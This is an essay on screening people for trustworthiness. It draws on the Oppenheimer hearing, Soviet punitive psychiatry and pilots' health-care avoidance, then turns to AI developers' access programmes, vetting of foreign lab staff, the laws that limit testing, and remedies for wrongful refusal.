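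The hearing was supposed to establish whether J. Robert Oppenheimer was a security risk. All three board members considered him loyal, but two voted against restoring his clearance, partly because they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision by four votes to one. It said it relied on defects in his character and on his associations, not on his opinions about the bomb.

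The Commission had brought the charges, chosen the board and then decided the final appeal. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance to see some of the documents in the case, while the FBI tapped his calls and gave Strauss reports of his conversations with those lawyers. Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the Commission was judging his reliability or punishing him for his advice.

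In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision against him because the Commission had run an unfair process and broken its own rules. She didn't retry the case, and the historian Alex Wellerstein titled his account *Oppenheimer: Vacated but not Vindicated* (2022).

### Soviet psychiatry

Soviet officials could avoid an awkward political trial by having a dissident declared insane. The psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky had developed the diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", an illness that supposedly progressed so slowly that a patient might have no hallucinations and seem normal to most people. Doctors could cite stubbornness, conflict with authority and "delusions of reform" as symptoms.

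The process looked like an ordinary insanity defence. After police charged someone with a political offence, investigators asked a panel of psychiatrists whether the person was mentally responsible. If the panel said no, a court could order indefinite confinement in a special hospital run by the interior ministry. A medical panel was supposed to review each case every six months, but doctors could treat a patient's insistence that they were sane as another symptom. Some patients were released only after renouncing their views.

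A second opinion offers no protection when the authorities can keep ordering evaluations until one gives the result they want. Petro Grigorenko, a general who campaigned for human rights, went before two psychiatric panels in 1969. The first, in Tashkent, found him sane. Investigators then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where a second panel found him mentally ill, and he spent years in confinement. American psychiatrists who examined him in 1978 found no mental illness.

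Some of the Soviet psychiatrists may have sincerely believed the diagnosis. Someone who risked prison to criticise the government could look irrational to a doctor who thought criticism was pointless. Better equipment wouldn't necessarily have helped. If researchers had trained a brain scanner to recognise people with sluggish schizophrenia, they would have trained it on the same diagnoses, and officials could have presented the results as objective.

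### Pilots who avoid doctors

A screen can also make people more dangerous when there is no political motive. Pilots must pass medical checks to keep flying and may lose their certificate if they report a new condition. The neurologist William Hoffman and his colleagues surveyed American pilots online between November 2019 and August 2021 and published the main results in 2022.

About 56 percent of the 3,765 pilots in one analysis said they had avoided health care because they feared losing their certificate, according to *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article from the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. Avoiding care here includes seeing a doctor informally to leave no record. About 27 percent had misrepresented or withheld health information.

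The researchers recruited these pilots through social media advertisements and Air Force clinics, not by random sampling, according to Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* (2023). Pilots with a grievance about the medical rules may have been more likely to respond, so the true rate could be lower. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same result, 55 percent of 1,405 pilots, from a similar Canadian survey with the same weakness.

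People seem to hide more about their health when they have more to lose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 66 percent of civilian pilots who fly for pay had avoided health care, compared with 44 percent of those who don't. If applicants for a life-changing enhancement behave similarly, medical questions will become less effective as the reward grows.

Suppose 100 pilots become depressed, and treatment would cure 60 of them. If all 100 could get treatment and keep flying, 40 depressed pilots would remain in the air. If the authorities instead ground everyone who reports depression, and half of the pilots conceal it, 50 untreated pilots will keep flying and the other 50 will lose their jobs, so the strict rule would make flying more dangerous. The rule would make flying safer if treatment cured fewer than 50 of the pilots, or if fewer than 40 concealed their depression. Regulators should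 try to measure both rates.

In the Ivins case, the Army could have learned a great deal by reading its anthrax researcher's psychiatric records. But if every employee knows that a supervisor will read such records, troubled employees may avoid treatment, leaving fewer records to read. An institution could reduce this problem by promising to act only on specific threats or dangerous impairment, and by publishing how often people keep their access after disclosing an illness.

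In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, 28 percent didn't want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, but 54 percent said they would report symptoms under a procedure that guaranteed no effect on their career. No regulator could guarantee this to everyone, since some pilots are unfit to fly. AIN's *Senate Committee Advances Aviation Mental Health Bill* (2026) describes a US bill to hire more medical examiners and reduce the backlog of pilots waiting for special permission to fly with a medical condition.

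### Who AI access programmes wrongly refuse

Today's AI access programmes don't ask about applicants' sexuality or politics, and losing access to a hacking model is much less serious than losing a career. But wrongful refusals mainly harm people who can't produce the usual documents.

Independent researchers have the clearest complaint, because they can't apply for the most permissive cyber tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In biology, the scheme that Feldman and colleagues propose would leave a retired virologist or a scientist between jobs with no institution to vouch for them. These rules have a reason, since an employer can supervise its staff and an independent researcher has no supervisor, but the rules also exclude harmless people without examining them.

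A developer may not notice these errors in its own statistics. Suppose 10,000 harmless people want access, of whom 9,000 work for recognised organisations and 1,000 are independent researchers. The developer approves 95 percent of the first group and none of the second, so its true specificity is 85.5 percent. But if the independent researchers never apply because the rules exclude them, the developer will calculate a specificity of 95 percent from its records.

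Small firms can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier, but a new firm with no accreditation needs evidence of recent work. Clients may prefer testers who already have the best models, which would make that evidence harder to get. Carter and Butchello recommend that platforms hosting biological tools use transparent and consistently applied criteria for legitimacy. A small laboratory could then see which criteria it doesn't meet. They also recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly.

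Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it refuses, how often it gives each reason, or how many refusals it later reverses. Neither appears to have published a right of appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic lets people reapply, but this doesn't give them an independent review. By contrast, the programme for dangerous pathogens reports each year how many people it barred, on what grounds, and how many appealed.

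### Foreign staff at American AI laboratories

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the dispute and warns that the department could impose the same controls on another model.

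The security case starts with an old rule in American export law that treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Employees of an AI laboratory may use unreleased models that are more capable and less restricted than the public versions. Someone testing whether such a model can help design a biological weapon might receive controlled information in its answer. A few employees can also copy the model itself, and a foreign government could pressure any of their relatives who live under its control.

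Excluding all foreigners would deprive American laboratories of many leading researchers, though. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China is recruiting top researchers, and those the laboratories turned away might go there.

A nationality rule would also be a poor test. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 foreign employees of AI laboratories would steal a model, compared with 1 in 10,000 Americans. Even then, the laboratories would have to exclude about 2,000 foreign employees to stop one thief. The rule also wouldn't stop American thieves, and the spies Ana Montes, Robert Hanssen and Jim Nicholson were all American citizens. Their cases don't show that foreigners are equally safe, because their jobs were closed to foreigners. If a theft could lead to millions of deaths, the rule might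 still be justified for the few employees who can copy the model, but not for the whole staff.

A Just Security proposal would judge people by their contacts and conduct, with more investigation for more sensitive jobs. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of official lists. Those who work with unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would answer questions about foreign travel, business ties and contacts. The few who could move a model's files or disable its safeguards would go through a process like a security clearance, with continuous vetting.

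This is much better than a ban, but it can still disadvantage people because of their nationality or family origin. A researcher whose parents live in Shanghai will travel there and talk to Chinese citizens more than a colleague from Ohio does, while a trained intelligence agent would try to have no visible contacts. Reviewers should therefore ask what a contact wants and what power they have over the employee, not just count trips. Some restrictions by nationality would remain, because the United States generally denies arms-export licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping those employees away from work designed to produce weapons-related answers, rather than from all advanced models.

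In California, an employer that uses an outside investigator's report for hiring must tell the candidate the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy. Some security specialists object to showing a suspected spy a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security proposes that the federal government keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but a wrongly accused engineer, much like Oppenheimer, would be unable to answer evidence he couldn't see. If laboratories adopt this arrangement, an independent reviewer with access to the full file should be able to overturn the recommendation.

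### What the law forbids

Several laws limit how institutions can test people, but they mostly protect employees and say much less about customers.

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from requiring or requesting that staff and job applicants take lie detector tests. It would prevent an AI company from routinely testing its engineers with a polygraph. The Act exempts government employers, lets the federal government test some defence and intelligence contractors' staff, and allows limited tests after a specific loss such as a theft. It doesn't cover written integrity tests, people who apply to use a model, or volunteers for an enhancement who aren't employees.

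The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disabilities or requiring a medical examination before offering someone a job, and a questionnaire designed to diagnose mental illness can count as a medical examination. An employer may exclude someone who poses a "direct threat", but only if an individual assessment shows a significant risk of substantial harm, so a diagnosis alone isn't enough.

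The Act also restricts businesses open to the public from using eligibility rules that needlessly screen out disabled people. American courts disagree about whether this rule covers services that exist only online, so its effect on AI access is uncertain. A screen for low empathy would be an obvious test case because, as Althaus and Baumann point out, autistic people tend to score lower on some forms of empathy but are no more malevolent than average.

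In Europe, the EU AI Act bans two practices that sound very close to screening for trustworthiness. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, and added bans on certain sexual imagery. They left these two earlier bans in place:

- *Social scoring.* Nobody may use AI to score people over time on their social behaviour or personality if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate, or that has nothing to do with where the data came from. This could reach a developer that refused people a coding model because software disliked their old posts about family quarrels. It probably wouldn't reach a check of whether someone's use of a biology model matched their declared project.
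- *Predicting crime from personality.* Nobody may use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. An automated personality test that refused likely hackers would come closest to this. But the ban is aimed mainly at policing, and it is unclear how far it reaches a private company protecting its own product. It also doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about actual criminal activity.

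Neither ban covers a questionnaire scored by hand, however badly it predicts behaviour. These laws also would not ordinarily prevent the checks developers rely on now, such as verifying an identity or a company's registration.

### Remedies for different errors

Institutions have several ways to reduce wrongful exclusion, and each works on a different kind of mistake.

| Remedy | Error it can correct | Error it can leave in place |
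|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials treat similar applicants differently | A bad rule, applied consistently |
| Written reasons | Mistakes of fact, such as confusing two people with the same name | True facts that have nothing to do with misuse |
| Independent appeal | The first judge has a grudge or an interest in the result | Prejudices that the new judge shares |
| Outside accreditation | Capable people have no recognised employer | Unfair refusals by the accreditor |
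| Audits of error by group | A pattern that no single case reveals | One-off mistakes |
| Expiry of adverse findings | A finding was once relevant but no longer is | A false finding, until it expires |

Eisenhower's criteria were public, and that didn't save Kameny. A plausible connection between each rule and misuse matters more than publication. Eisenhower strengthened that connection in one of his own rules. The original order counted treatment for a serious mental disorder against an employee unless there was satisfactory evidence of a cure. Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10548* (1954) replaced this with illness that a competent medical authority thought might seriously impair the employee's judgement or reliability. The new rule was still open to abuse, but it was based on the effect of an illness instead of treating the illness as disqualifying.

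Written reasons also help impostors work out what to change. A developer can tell an applicant that it couldn't verify their employer without explaining how it tried. It should be more willing to give details when the reason is an allegation about the applicant, who may be the only one who knows it is false.

Independent appeals could help a lot if the second examination is much better than the first. The screen described earlier flags about 50,000 harmless people and 9 misusers from a million applicants. If all of them appealed, and reviewers reversed 60 percent of the wrongful refusals and 5 percent of the correct ones, the developer would admit about 30,000 more harmless people and, on average, fewer than one more misuser. If the reviewers had no new evidence and reversed 60 percent of all refusals, they would admit five or six of the misusers.

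Accreditation would help independent researchers most. A professional body could examine a researcher's past work, call references and vouch for the person as an employer would. It would need to charge little, and it shouldn't depend on established firms that don't want competitors. An institution that relies on accreditation would also have to accept that accreditors, like any other testers, can be wrong or corrupt.

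Audits are difficult because a developer never learns what most refused applicants would have done. But it could give a random sample of refused applications to new reviewers, without telling them the first decision, and compare approval rates by group. If the new reviewers would approve 30 of 200 refused independent researchers but only 10 of 200 refused company employees, the first reviewers were probably too hard on independent researchers. Such an audit wouldn't detect prejudice in the rules themselves. Eisenhower's order required the Civil Service Commission to look for unfair treatment and report on it at least twice a year, but the dismissals of gay employees continued.

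The simplest of these remedies is to let findings expire, after a period that depends on what was found. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission was still using an eleven-year-old lie against Oppenheimer, although he had since handled some of the country's most important secrets. But a patient deceiver can wait for a bad record to expire, so institutions should keep evidence of planned violence much longer than evidence of debt or a minor offence. Even a five-year limit on all findings would have cleared Kameny's 1956 arrest by the time he lost his appeal in 1961. Under the same limit, the report Ivins's counsellor made in 2000 that he planned to poison a young woman would still have been on file when the anthrax letters were sent a year later.
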